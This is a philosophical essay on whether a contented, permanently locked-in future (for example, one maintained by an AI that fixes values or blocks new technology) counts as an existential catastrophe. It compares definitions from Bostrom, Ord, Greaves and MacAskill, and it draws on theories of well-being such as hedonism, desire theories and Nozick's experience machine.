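The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, suggests thinking of the world's development as a set of graphs over time, showing, for example, how rich people are, how happy they are, and how well things are going overall. Some good deeds mainly help people now. Others speed up progress that would have come anyway, as Edison did with the light bulb. A trajectory change alters the course of the graphs. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, and losing a much-loved species of dolphin would be a small one. The US Constitution was also a trajectory change, because it could easily have been different and is now hard to amend.

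Beckstead thinks the far future may inherit some of today's norms, values and political systems in a similar way. We can usually expect later generations to solve any problem we could solve for them now. But if their values have changed, they may not agree that it is a problem, which is the situation in a contented locked-in future. In a later restatement, Beckstead adds that astronomical losses may come from a lower quality of life instead of a smaller population, which fits the mature case.

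If existential catastrophes are the worst trajectory changes, the definition needs a threshold for how bad a change must be. Ord leaves this vague, but says that in an existential catastrophe the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Michael Aird would amend Ord's definition to require the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. Aird calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

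These smaller losses can still be enormous. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Aird quotes the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. If equal amounts of suffering and happiness cancel out, this universe is worth half as much as an entirely happy one, so it has not lost the vast majority of the attainable value. It still contains more suffering than the Earth ever could.

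A contented locked-in future could be either an existential or a non-existential catastrophe by Aird's distinction. Suppose the future would otherwise have been worth 100. A mature civilization that lacks one of ten equally important goods is worth 90, so the loss is clearly non-existential. For a total utilitarian, the Earthbound civilization is clearly an existential catastrophe, because it is worth almost nothing compared with a future among the stars. But someone who thinks that extra people add less and less value might put the Earthbound civilization at 35. That would be a loss of most of the value, though perhaps not the vast majority, so it is unclear which of Aird's categories applies.

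Someone who measures loss by degree can say that the lock-in destroyed 65 percent of the value without deciding whether that loss crosses a threshold for existential catastrophe. The shaped-preferences and open-door cases still compare with the Earthbound case as they do under the expected-value definition.

### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

The lack of a yes-or-no verdict matters mostly if people want to base decisions on one, as Bostrom does. *Astronomical Waste* argues that every year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of potential happy lives, but concludes that utilitarians should maximize the probability that settlement eventually happens, rather than the speed of progress. Bostrom's later rule, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is for people acting out of impersonal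 concern for humanity as a whole.

Beckstead objects that Bostrom's argument supports a broader goal than preventing existential catastrophe. If the far future matters most, we should look at an action's whole effect on the world's trajectory, which can be improved in other ways too. Extinction is a far bigger problem than a social norm that makes the future one millionth worse, but the norm might be much easier to change.

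Bostrom replied to Beckstead by e-mail that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until all that remains is "maximize expected good" and it reaches "perfect sterility". He added that getting permanently locked into a "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential risk. He conceded that the concept is less useful if there are many roughly equally plausible futures that vary continuously from bad to good. But extinction is more or less all or nothing, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", or come ever closer to the best course.

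In their January 2026 paper, MacAskill and Assadi turn these remarks into a premise they call Dichotomy, which concerns how much difference intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. It holds that nearly all of the probability lies in two clusters of outcomes, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can move outcomes outside these clusters. Maxipok then follows if we can change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and if differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between the two clusters. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes this all-or-nothing view as an implicit basis for Bostrom's principle.

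A contented civilization worth 35 out of 100 would lie in the gap between the clusters. If such civilizations are a serious possibility, Dichotomy is false. MacAskill and Assadi make a similar point about a permanent dictatorship, which could be anywhere from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. They also think different groups might divide up space, in which case the total value would depend on how much space went to groups with good values.

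Their last general argument is that if we don't know whether the future is dichotomous, we should average over the possibilities, and the average will put some probability in the middle. They admit this is too hasty, because the dichotomous possibilities could still dominate if much more were at stake in them.

### Whether a locked-in civilization can approach the best track

As MacAskill and Assadi understand Bostrom's suggestion, a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90 percent. They compare this to a planet's gravity capturing an object that passes close enough.

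The suggestion requires the civilization to keep changing, which a lock-in may prevent. Suppose an open civilization starts at 1 percent of the best possible value and halves its distance from the best every thousand years. It reaches about 50 percent after one thousand years, 75 percent after two thousand and 94 percent after four thousand. An AI that fixed everything at the start would keep it at 1 percent permanently, and one that did so after a thousand years would keep it at about 50 percent. So even if every open civilization would eventually reach the best track, lock-in could stop civilizations at any point before then. Lock-in would also be a greater loss in that case, because the futures it replaced would have been so good.

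But a lock-in does not have to stop all improvement. An AI could permanently protect free debate and fair decision-making without fixing what people decide. *Beyond Maxipok* calls a good process of this sort "good reflective governance", and argues that it could be stable because a civilization that reflects well would take care to keep doing so. The essay also argues that nearly all great futures would come about this way, since they require many correct decisions and nobody would get them all right by chance. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom also thought it promising to aim for a civilization that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty well.

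This would not rescue any of the test cases. The Earthbound AI blocks new technology whatever anyone concludes, and the mature civilization never gets the good that its founders left out. The open-door civilization is free to reflect and change, but we have stipulated that it never will. *Beyond Maxipok* also describes stable conditions other than good reflective governance, such as a reflective dictatorship that misses what is valuable. It predicts that these would mostly lead to futures that are bad or merely "fine", and that "fine" futures would be worth little compared with great ones. If contented locked-in futures are "fine" in this sense, they belong in the low cluster and do not count against Dichotomy.

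MacAskill and Assadi doubt that even rulers able to reflect would converge on the best society. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might arrange never to hear moral arguments that they expected to find persuasive. Even very rich people might keep spending on themselves rather than on doing good, because some selfish wants, such as the desire to be the richest person alive, have no limit when many people share them. People may also be wrong about what is good, and fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

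One reply to MacAskill and Assadi is that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than serve a particular cause, should come to agree more about what is right if they share their evidence. An AI instructed to do whatever turned out to be right could take part in this convergence, but one instructed to keep a billion people content on Earth could not, even if it knew everything the others knew.

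A mostly great future may not require full moral agreement. *Convergence and Compromise*, another Forethought essay, considers a future in which only some people reach the right moral view, or people care only partly about the overall good, and then trade or compromise with the rest. If mostly great futures are hard to achieve, the essay rates such bargaining as the most likely way to reach one, though only under the right conditions. But if a single AI has fixed everyone's values, there may be nobody with a different view to bargain with.

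### Dividing up the effect of an action

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money they control. The gain in expected value from the action is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

where

- Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe, with the action and on the baseline.
- Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future if no existential catastrophe happens, again with the action and on the baseline.

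If an existential catastrophe is worth zero, expected value is PxKx with the action and PbKb without it, and the formula gives the difference. The first term, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe doesn't happen. Someone who follows maxipok considers only existential impact.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this with a strong world government. New biological weapons have made it possible for small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at every future time. If we set Kb at 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95, and the gain is

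(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

People who followed maxipok would form the world government and make the future worse in expectation. With these figures, the government would be worth forming only if the risk of extinction were above 5 percent.

A loss of 5 percent is far too small to be an existential catastrophe on anyone's definition. A contented lock-in may come much closer to qualifying as one. Suppose an AI would remove the same 1 percent risk by permanently fixing a contented civilization worth 0.3. Expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.3, a loss of about 70 percent.

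If the loss threshold (α in Greaves's formula) is 90 percent, the lock-in is not an existential catastrophe. The AI raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 percent, so someone who follows maxipok should switch it on. If the threshold is 50 percent, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe, and the AI reduces the probability of an OK outcome from 99 percent to zero. The formula then needs an extra term, because this catastrophe is worth 0.3 rather than zero.

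| Loss threshold | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Value of the catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | +0.01 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 50 percent | −0.99 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.69 |

Changing the threshold reverses what someone should do under maxipok, even though the AI makes the future worse by the same amount either way. This is a strong reason to measure the loss from contented lock-ins by degree, at least when so much depends on the decision.

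### Replies and a lower threshold

Some replies to MacAskill and Assadi defend a more modest version of maxipok. One objection is that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other simple rule. A single counterexample doesn't settle that. This objection is fair to Bostrom, who presented maxipok as a rule of thumb from the start.

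The same reply proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best futures would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, and people who followed maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The table's lock-in would be an exception, since it keeps about 30 percent of the value. How rare such exceptions are depends on how much better the alternatives would be than a contented civilization.

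Another reply is that it's easier to cooperate on maxipok than on improving the future in general. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This advantage is real, but it comes from the part of maxipok that concerns extinction. If governments agreed to avoid every existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, they would have to decide whether a contented Earth was one, which would again require them to agree on values.

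MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on a wider class of "grand challenges", which they define as events surrounded by decisions that change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. This is still a threshold, but nearly any worldwide lock-in would pass it. The size of the loss would affect how urgent the lock-in was, but not whether it deserved attention.

They recommend delaying irreversible decisions, for example through clauses in major treaties that require countries to reauthorize them. They also recommend improving whatever does get locked in. Maxipok gives no reason to improve a lock-in that will be an existential catastrophe either way, even if the people living under it could be much happier.

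## Where the verdicts differ: the standard of comparison and the chance of change

Two people can agree on how good a contented, locked-in civilization would be and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. One may compare it with the best future humanity could have had, and the other with the future humanity could have expected. They may also disagree about how much a slim chance of escape matters, or about whether people have lost anything if they could change course but never do.

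### One example with stipulated values

The values in this example are stipulated, not estimated. The best possible future is worth 100. An open future, in which humanity survives and nobody has locked anything in, is worth 40 on average. A contented locked-in future is worth 5, and extinction is worth 0. Under another theory of value, the contented locked-in future might be worth 90, but the example keeps it at 5 throughout.

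*No easy eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a very good future, defines how much an outcome is worth by comparing uncertain outcomes. On that approach, saying the lock-in is worth 5 means that it would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 95 percent chance of extinction.

The lock-in loses 95 percent of the value when measured against the best future, no matter how likely humanity was to reach that future or to die out instead.

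If an existential catastrophe is a large loss of expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose, we also need to know humanity's prospects just before the lock-in. The table gives three possibilities, also stipulated.

| Chances of extinction, lock-in and an open future | Expected value before | Value after lock-in | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 21.5 | 5 | −77% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 5.5 | 5 | −9% |
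| 90%, 5%, 5% | 2.25 | 5 | +122% |

With the first set of chances, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe if the loss threshold is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent. With the second, it falls far short of both thresholds. With the third, expected value more than doubles, so the same lock-in is an existential eucatastrophe.

With these values, the loss in expected value could never reach the 90 percent threshold. Even if an open future had been certain, the fall from 40 to 5 would be a loss of only 87.5 percent. So however likely an open future was, someone who compares the lock-in with the best future will call it an existential catastrophe, and someone who uses expected value and the 90 percent threshold will not.

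The result also depends on the assumption that open futures average 40. *No easy eutopia* is named for the view that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of what is possible, and that many that seem fantastically advanced fall far short. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses an example in which the futures where humanity survives are worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. If open futures averaged 10 instead of 40, the first set of chances would give an expected value of 6.5, and the lock-in would lose only 23 percent of it. The expected loss from giving up ordinary open futures is therefore smaller if one expects those futures to be worse.

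### Whether the starting point should matter

All three rows of the table end in the same civilization, whose people live the same lives. It seems odd that whether their world is an existential catastrophe should depend on how likely their ancestors were to kill themselves off.

It is also inconvenient, because nobody knows those chances. In a 2019 talk, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at roughly one in six, and said he did not expect everyone who read his evidence to reach the same figure. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. If it fell to one in a million per century, humanity would last about a million centuries on average. Two people with identical values could therefore classify the same lock-in differently because one of them expected the danger to pass. They would not disagree for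 this reason if they compared the lock-in with the best future.

A reckless group might also try to exploit the definition by creating a danger and then offering a lock-in as the remedy. The definition still gives a sensible account of what the group did, as long as nobody judges the lock-in alone. Suppose the group makes the world so dangerous that humanity's prospects drop from the first row of the table to the third. The lock-in that follows is a eucatastrophe by itself. But the danger had already reduced expected value from 21.5 to 2.25, a loss of almost 90 percent, and the two steps together still lose 77 percent.

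Even so, the dependence on prior prospects is mostly a merit. An event can rescue people and still leave them far short of the best they could have had. For example, getting into a lifeboat improves the prospects of people on a sinking ship, even though a lifeboat is a poor place to live.

The comparison with the best future can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose people with the prospects in the third row follow maxipok and count both extinction and the lock-in as existential catastrophes. The lock-in would reduce their chance of an "OK outcome" from 5 percent to zero. Because they put a world worth 5 in the same category as a world worth nothing, they would refuse the lock-in, even though it would more than double the expected value of their future.

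Bostrom uses both standards in the same paper. His test for a dismal flaw refers to the value that "could otherwise have been realized", which suggests a comparison with the best future. But to calculate the loss from an existential catastrophe, he asks how much value "would come to exist in its absence", which suggests a forecast. In the example, the best future has a value of 100 and the forecast is at most 40. The best future is more useful for describing how far a civilization falls short, while a forecast is more useful for judging the event that produced it.

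Using a forecast as the standard of comparison has the awkward consequence that the more inevitable a lock-in seems beforehand, the less of a catastrophe it is when it comes. Suppose extinction is impossible, but there is a 95 percent chance of a lock-in and a 5 percent chance of an open future. Expected value is then 6.75, and the lock-in reduces it by only 26 percent. Greaves describes the general effect: if a bad outcome is already almost certain, its arrival changes little because it is close to being the status quo, while the unlikely good outcome would be a eucatastrophe.

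That makes sense for someone who can only wait and see, but it would mislead a founder deciding whether to switch on the AI. The founder should compare the lock-in with what would happen without it. In this case that is an open future worth 40, so switching on the AI would lose 87.5 percent of that value. With the chances in the first row, ruling out the lock-in leaves two chances in seven of extinction and five in seven of an open future. The expected value is then about 28.6, so the lock-in loses 82.5 percent rather than 77 percent.

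### A narrow chance of escape

So far the example has assumed that nobody can ever undo the lock-in. If there is a chance q that it gives way to an open future, its expected value is 5 + 35q. A 1 percent chance of escape raises this from 5 to 5.35, so the loss from the original 21.5 is still 75 percent. The loss drops below half when the chance of escape exceeds about 16 percent. (The figure is about 19 percent if the lock-ins that humanity already had reason to expect were just as easy to escape.)

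If we measure loss by the best future still open to humanity, any real chance of escape means that humanity has lost nothing, because the best future could still happen. Greaves rejects this measure with a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and advanced technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but somebody has about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. Greaves accepts that this chance improves the situation, but not enough to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe.

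If the unlikely escape does happen, Greaves would say that an existential catastrophe was followed by an existential eucatastrophe. We can then say that, given what people knew at the time, the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, and also that it turned out much better than they expected.

Greaves also doubts that any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Skipping a party may seem to rule out a life with someone you would have met there, but you could still meet that person some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place. If so, nothing reduces potential in this sense, not even extinction.

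Counting only realistic possibilities would make potential depend on probabilities again, and any cutoff would produce sudden jumps in potential. If we ignored every future with less than a 1 percent chance, humanity would lose none of its potential in a lock-in with a 1.1 percent chance of escape, but 95 percent of it in a lock-in with a 0.9 percent chance. The two lock-ins have almost the same expected value, 5.385 and 5.315. Greaves concludes that an event can be an existential catastrophe just by making much worse futures far more likely and much better ones far less likely.

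A similar problem affects the word "unrecoverable", which Ord uses for collapses and dystopias. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that if the word means "unlikely to recover", humanity may already be in an unrecoverable state, since its present chance of a great future may be low. In the second row of the table, humanity has only a 10 percent chance of an open future before any lock-in. A lock-in with a 10 percent chance of escape would leave that chance unchanged and remove the 60 percent chance of extinction, so expected value would rise from 5.5 to 8.5. Calling the world unrecoverable only after this lock-in would be misleading.

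A lock-in that might break down may still not offer a good chance of escape. Bostrom notes that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely something is to end it, but it may end in collapse or extinction instead of further progress. Arepo quotes Ord's remark that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity would then be much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to fulfill its potential. Suppose a lock-in has a 16 percent chance of opening up, but also a 50 percent chance of collapsing into extinction almost at once. Its expected value is then 8.1, a loss of 62 percent from 21.5. Without the risk of collapse, the same chance of escape would reduce the loss to about half.

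### What humanity could achieve by acting well

We might instead define potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This measure takes account of low probabilities, so it can handle cases where there is only a small chance of escape. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about, such as a permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not act well in them. Assuming that humanity follows the best possible course rules out the dictatorship from the start.

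This objection is especially strong against Ord, who writes in *The Precipice* that humanity's potential is a matter of what it can achieve through the combined actions of every human. That includes the dictator, so on a strict reading, no human dictatorship destroys humanity's potential as long as the dictator could give up power. An AI that nobody could overrule would destroy it, even if life under the AI were much better.

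One could avoid this result by holding fixed the behavior of whoever imposes the lock-in and asking what everyone else could achieve by acting well. The takeover would then count as destroying most of humanity's potential if the regime had a 99 percent chance of surviving even a perfectly organized revolt, but not if people could easily remove it and never tried. This repair seems to handle Greaves's example, but it requires us to say who is imposing what on whom. That may be unclear in a contented civilization, particularly if the arrangement developed gradually or its founders died long ago.

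Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value, so it would be less confusing to speak of expected value from the start. The argument works by elimination, showing that two other measures give the wrong answer about dictatorships, but not that every alternative would. A repaired version of the acting-well measure might avoid this problem. Whether anyone should want one depends mainly on the open-door case.

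### Unable and unwilling

Suppose the open-door civilization is worth 5 as it stands but would be worth 80 if its members acted as well as they could, the same value humanity could have achieved before. If we measure loss by what people could achieve by acting well, they have lost nothing. But they will never change course, so the expected value of their future is 5, which is 77 percent below the first row of the table.

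Michael Aird has asked what we should say if humanity keeps its potential but does not use it well. By asking this separately, he distinguishes losing potential from wasting it. Ord makes the same distinction in his talk when he says our choices will determine whether we "fulfill our potential or squander our chance at greatness". He describes potential there as what humanity could achieve if it survives the present danger and continues "striving for a better world". The open-door people have stopped striving, but they could still achieve just as much if they started again.

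The best defense of this distinction comes from Ord's plan to secure humanity's potential before anyone decides how to use it. Securing potential can be a separate first step only if it does not depend on later generations choosing well. If potential were expected value, the present generation could secure it only by also making it likely that later generations would choose well. That might tempt people to control what their descendants wanted, which could itself become a lock-in.

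Loss and waste also call for different remedies, because people can prevent an irreversible lock-in only before it happens but can stop wasting an opportunity at any time. An argument that gave the open-door civilization an even chance of changing course would raise its expected value from 5 to 22.5. The same argument would achieve nothing in the Earthbound case, because the AI would still block new technology.

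Someone who prefers expected value can accept all of this. The two civilizations have the same expected value until the argument appears, and they differ in how much good the argument would do. That difference is a reason to try persuasion only in the open-door civilization, but not a reason to think that civilization is better off if nobody ever finds such an argument.

Bostrom can be cited on both sides. His definition mentions the "destruction" of potential, and the open-door civilization has destroyed nothing. But he later restates it as the failure of intelligent life to realize its potential, and that civilization has failed in this way. When he argues for keeping humanity's options open, he says that future people should have great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely". The open-door people lack that propensity, though they may have the powers. He also wants future people's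 values to remain uncorrupted, so that they are more likely to want what is valuable.

Wasted potential can also become lost potential. Suppose the open-door civilization stays on Earth for a billion years. At the rate Ord estimates, it would lose about a fifth of its potential as galaxies moved out of reach. It would lose the rest when the brightening Sun made Earth uninhabitable and everyone died. If waste doesn't count as loss, the existential catastrophe is the brightening of the Sun, and the billion years of inaction before it were harmless apart from the delay. Cotton-Barratt and Ord rejected the extinction-only definition because it led to a very similar conclusion, that the catastrophe was the supervolcano that wiped out a doomed regime rather than the regime itself.

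It is also hard to believe that people could remain free to change course for a billion years and never do so. As with Bostrom's plateaus, even a tiny chance of restlessness in each century would almost certainly add up to a change. For them never to change, something such as their education, their genes or an AI would have to keep their preferences fixed. We could then doubt that they were really free to change, and their situation would be much like the shaped-preferences case. Mere unwillingness is more plausible over a few centuries, but that would still leave plenty of time to change course.

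The distinction between loss and waste is therefore more useful for deciding what to do about a contented civilization than for deciding how bad it would be. People who use the concept of existential catastrophe to set priorities have good reason to include both loss and waste. Otherwise a civilization that kept every option open but never used any would count as an acceptable outcome.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

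Bostrom and Ord both require the loss of potential to be permanent, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition does not. The difference matters in Greaves's case of a sadist who tortures an astronomical number of people this century, with life returning to normal after 2200.

If the torture in the example is worth −20, expected value falls from 21.5 to 1.5, a loss of 93 percent, which exceeds even the higher threshold. But people in 2200 have the same prospects ahead of them as if the sadist had never lived. Under the definitions in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, this is a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity keeps most of its potential.

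Greaves acknowledges in a note that "permanent" is ambiguous here. If we always count from the present, the loss is permanent, because nothing after 2200 can undo the torture. To exclude the case, we have to count from each later date and ask whether the future from then on is still much worse than it would have been.

Greaves accepts that the extra condition has drawbacks, since it makes the definition more complicated and limits it to fewer cases. Somebody who could prevent the torture would have as much reason to do so whether or not they called it an existential catastrophe.

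The condition matters much less for contented lock-ins. They involve no burst of suffering, so the whole loss is what humanity gives up. That loss can be very large only if the lock-in lasts an extremely long time or leaves humanity with worse prospects afterwards. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. By Ord's estimate, a contented lock-in sure to end safely after a million years would reduce humanity's potential by one part in 5,000.

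A much longer lock-in could meet one condition without meeting the other. If galaxies kept moving out of reach at the same rate, humanity would have lost more than 60 percent of its potential by the end of a five-billion-year lock-in. At a 50 percent threshold, this is an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. It is less clear whether it is one under Bostrom's, because the lock-in ended but humanity can never get back the galaxies it lost.

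### The four cases compared

The table below applies the definitions to the four test cases under three assumptions: each civilization is worth 5 out of 100, escape is impossible in the first three cases, and the loss threshold is 50 percent. For the mature case, the first assumption means that the missing good accounts for most of the attainable value. The percentages in the last three rows are the earlier chances of extinction, lock-in and an open future.

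| Definition | Earthbound | Mature | Shaped preferences | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction only | Not while it lasts | Not while it lasts | Not while it lasts | Not while it lasts |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes if mature technology is out of reach, otherwise unclear |
| Ord, by the best future still open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ord, by what humanity could achieve if it acted well | Yes, unless the AI is part of humanity | Yes, unless the AI is part of humanity | Yes, unless the AI is part of humanity | No |
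| Expected value, from 20%, 30%, 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if some event made people unwilling to change |
| Expected value, from 60%, 30%, 10% | No | No | No | No |
| Expected value, from 90%, 5%, 5% | No, a eucatastrophe | No, a eucatastrophe | No, a eucatastrophe | No, a eucatastrophe if some event brought it about |

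## Where the verdicts differ: how much a contented life is worth

If the best possible future is worth 100, a contented locked-in civilization worth 5 is an existential catastrophe by most standards, but one worth 90 counts as a catastrophe only under Bostrom's descriptive test for stagnation. The civilization's worth has to come from a theory of value, because none of the evaluative definitions supplies it. That theory settles how good the contented lives are and how much a larger number of them would add.

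### Satisfaction, pleasure and desire

The theory most favorable to contented people is that a life goes well to the extent that the person is satisfied with it. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute notes that such theories are popular with social scientists and the public, although philosophers barely discuss them. If one of them is correct, nobody in the shaped-preferences case is badly off, because the AI has made sure everyone is satisfied. The paper argues that these theories are a kind of desire theory, in which what counts is whether people's lives as a whole match what they want, and that all theories of that kind are implausible.

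The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard accounts: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. For a hedonist, a pleasure is worth the same whether it comes from an AI's conditioning or from an afternoon with friends. The shaped-preferences case is therefore as good as the Earthbound case if its people feel as good. The good missing from the mature case is a loss to someone only if it would have made them feel better.

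But hedonists disagree about which pleasures count most. In one thought experiment, a soul in heaven must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, so by his measure a long enough oyster life would be better. Many people would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill could agree with them, because he held that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are by nature more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure. If the very many happy minds of the mature case had only simple pleasures, Bentham might approve of their civilization, but Mill would not. Critics have long complained that Mill's view is not really hedonism, since it seems to value some pleasures for something other than their pleasantness.

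Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. *Desire-fulfillment theory* quotes the economist John Harsanyi's principle that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". An AI can meet that criterion by changing the world to suit people's wants or, as in the shaped-preferences case, by changing their wants to suit the world.

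Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug suggests that satisfying a manufactured want may be worth nothing. The drug gives no pleasure, but the addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for it, which a free supply always satisfies. If every satisfied desire made a life better, people would have a good reason to become addicted. Desire theorists can reply that wants about one's life as a whole take priority, and that most people do not want to be addicts. But the AI could shape those wants too, until people wanted exactly the life they had.

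Another reply is that only informed desires count. An orphan raised in a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he has no idea what being a cook or a gardener is like, and his life might have gone better outside. The Earthbound people are like him if they have never heard of the technology that the AI blocks. Telling them about it would show whether their contentment depended on ignorance.

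An AI might also shape preferences so thoroughly that people would keep them even if fully informed. John Rawls imagined a similar case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some people think counting grass would be the best life for her, as long as she doesn't have a neurosis. They should probably also think that a quiet life on Earth is best for a well-informed population that wants nothing more.

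### Preferences that suit the circumstances

Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people form them by lowering their hopes to fit poverty or oppression. Martha Nussbaum argues that satisfying such preferences does not make people better off, and that theories of well-being based on preferences, even informed ones, are therefore false. A defender of these theories can reply that deprived people usually still want more but have settled for the best they could get, and that their lives go badly because their stronger desires are unsatisfied. This reply does not work for the shaped-preferences case, because the AI has left no stronger desires to satisfy.

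The usual examples also involve hardship that an outsider can recognize, such as hunger or violence. If the people in the shaped-preferences case are healthy and safe, the only sign that something is wrong with their preferences is where those preferences came from. But everyone's preferences come from somewhere, and parents shape their children's without asking permission. Perhaps the important difference is whose interests the shaping serves. Good parents try to prepare a child for a life that will be good for the child, whereas this AI shaped people's preferences to suit its arrangement. It is also plausible that these people lack autonomy, but that kind of claim is dangerous in general because it gives outsiders an excuse to ignore what people think of their own lives.

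It also matters whether the AI replaces existing preferences or forms new ones. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that would change what a man cares about and make him more satisfied over his lifetime. He loves his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would have had a very satisfying life without the pill. Taking it could be bad for him because he would lose those attachments, even if his life afterwards would not be bad. Similarly, the first generation whose preferences the AI changed may have lost a great deal, but their great-grandchildren never had the old attachments to lose.

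### Goods that people do not miss

According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life better even if the person does not want them. If the good missing from the mature case is on the list, each of its many minds has a worse life than it could have had. Autonomy might also be on the list. If so, shaping people's preferences harms them no matter how satisfied they are.

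A common objection is that these theories are elitist, because they imply that satisfied people lack something they neither want nor would enjoy. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, in which such goods benefit only those who want or enjoy them. On that theory, giving knowledge to minds with no curiosity would not improve their lives. The founders' mistake would have been to create minds that could not benefit from knowledge.

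The missing good might not be part of anyone's life. If a world containing only a painting by Vermeer has any value, it is not because the painting is good for somebody. A mature civilization might lack beauty or untouched nature that has this impersonal value, even if all its members had the best possible lives. Welfarists, who think that only well-being ultimately matters, would deny that it lacked anything important.

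### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feeling content is not enough is Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974. The machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and you will not remember plugging in. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for you, and hedonism implies that it would be. It follows that hedonism is false. Nozick thought the example also counted against desire theories, because he believed contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it".

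Most people say they would not plug into an experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent of participants refused in one study and 71 percent in another. But the answers depend heavily on how researchers describe the choice. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, only 13 percent chose reality. When Dan Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life plugged in, 55 percent chose the machine for her. Weijers concludes in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that people refuse the original offer mainly because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

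Status quo bias could distort judgments about a contented lock-in. People today may dislike the Earthbound civilization partly because it is unfamiliar, and people born there might refuse to leave partly because any other life is unfamiliar to them. Neither reaction is good evidence of which life is better.

Bramble replies that Nozick's argument does not depend on what people would choose. Asking what they would choose only helps people see that plugged-in lives are not the best ones, which may be true even if bias explains their choice. Critics can answer that people's judgment about which life is better is distorted too. Roger Crisp, for example, suggests that early humans who valued honesty and real achievement were harder to deceive and won more respect, so evolution may have made people value these things whether or not they make lives better. Bramble wants such critics to explain which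 intuitions about well-being, if any, are not open to the same doubt.

A newer version of the argument avoids the choice by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. In one study, more than 90 percent of participants said that a stranger should choose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this result badly flawed because participants could not give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good.

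Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the Earthbound people have real friends and children, and they really write the poems they seem to write. They are out of touch with reality only if the AI conceals what it is doing, for example by letting them believe that they govern themselves. Fred Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism in which pleasure counts for less when people take it in something false. It would then discount the pleasure these people take in their democracy, but not the pleasure they take in one another's company. Nozick also cared about people's ability to respond to reality by changing it. The Earthbound people can do this in their own gardens and families, but not on any larger scale that requires new technology.

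### Common-sense utopia

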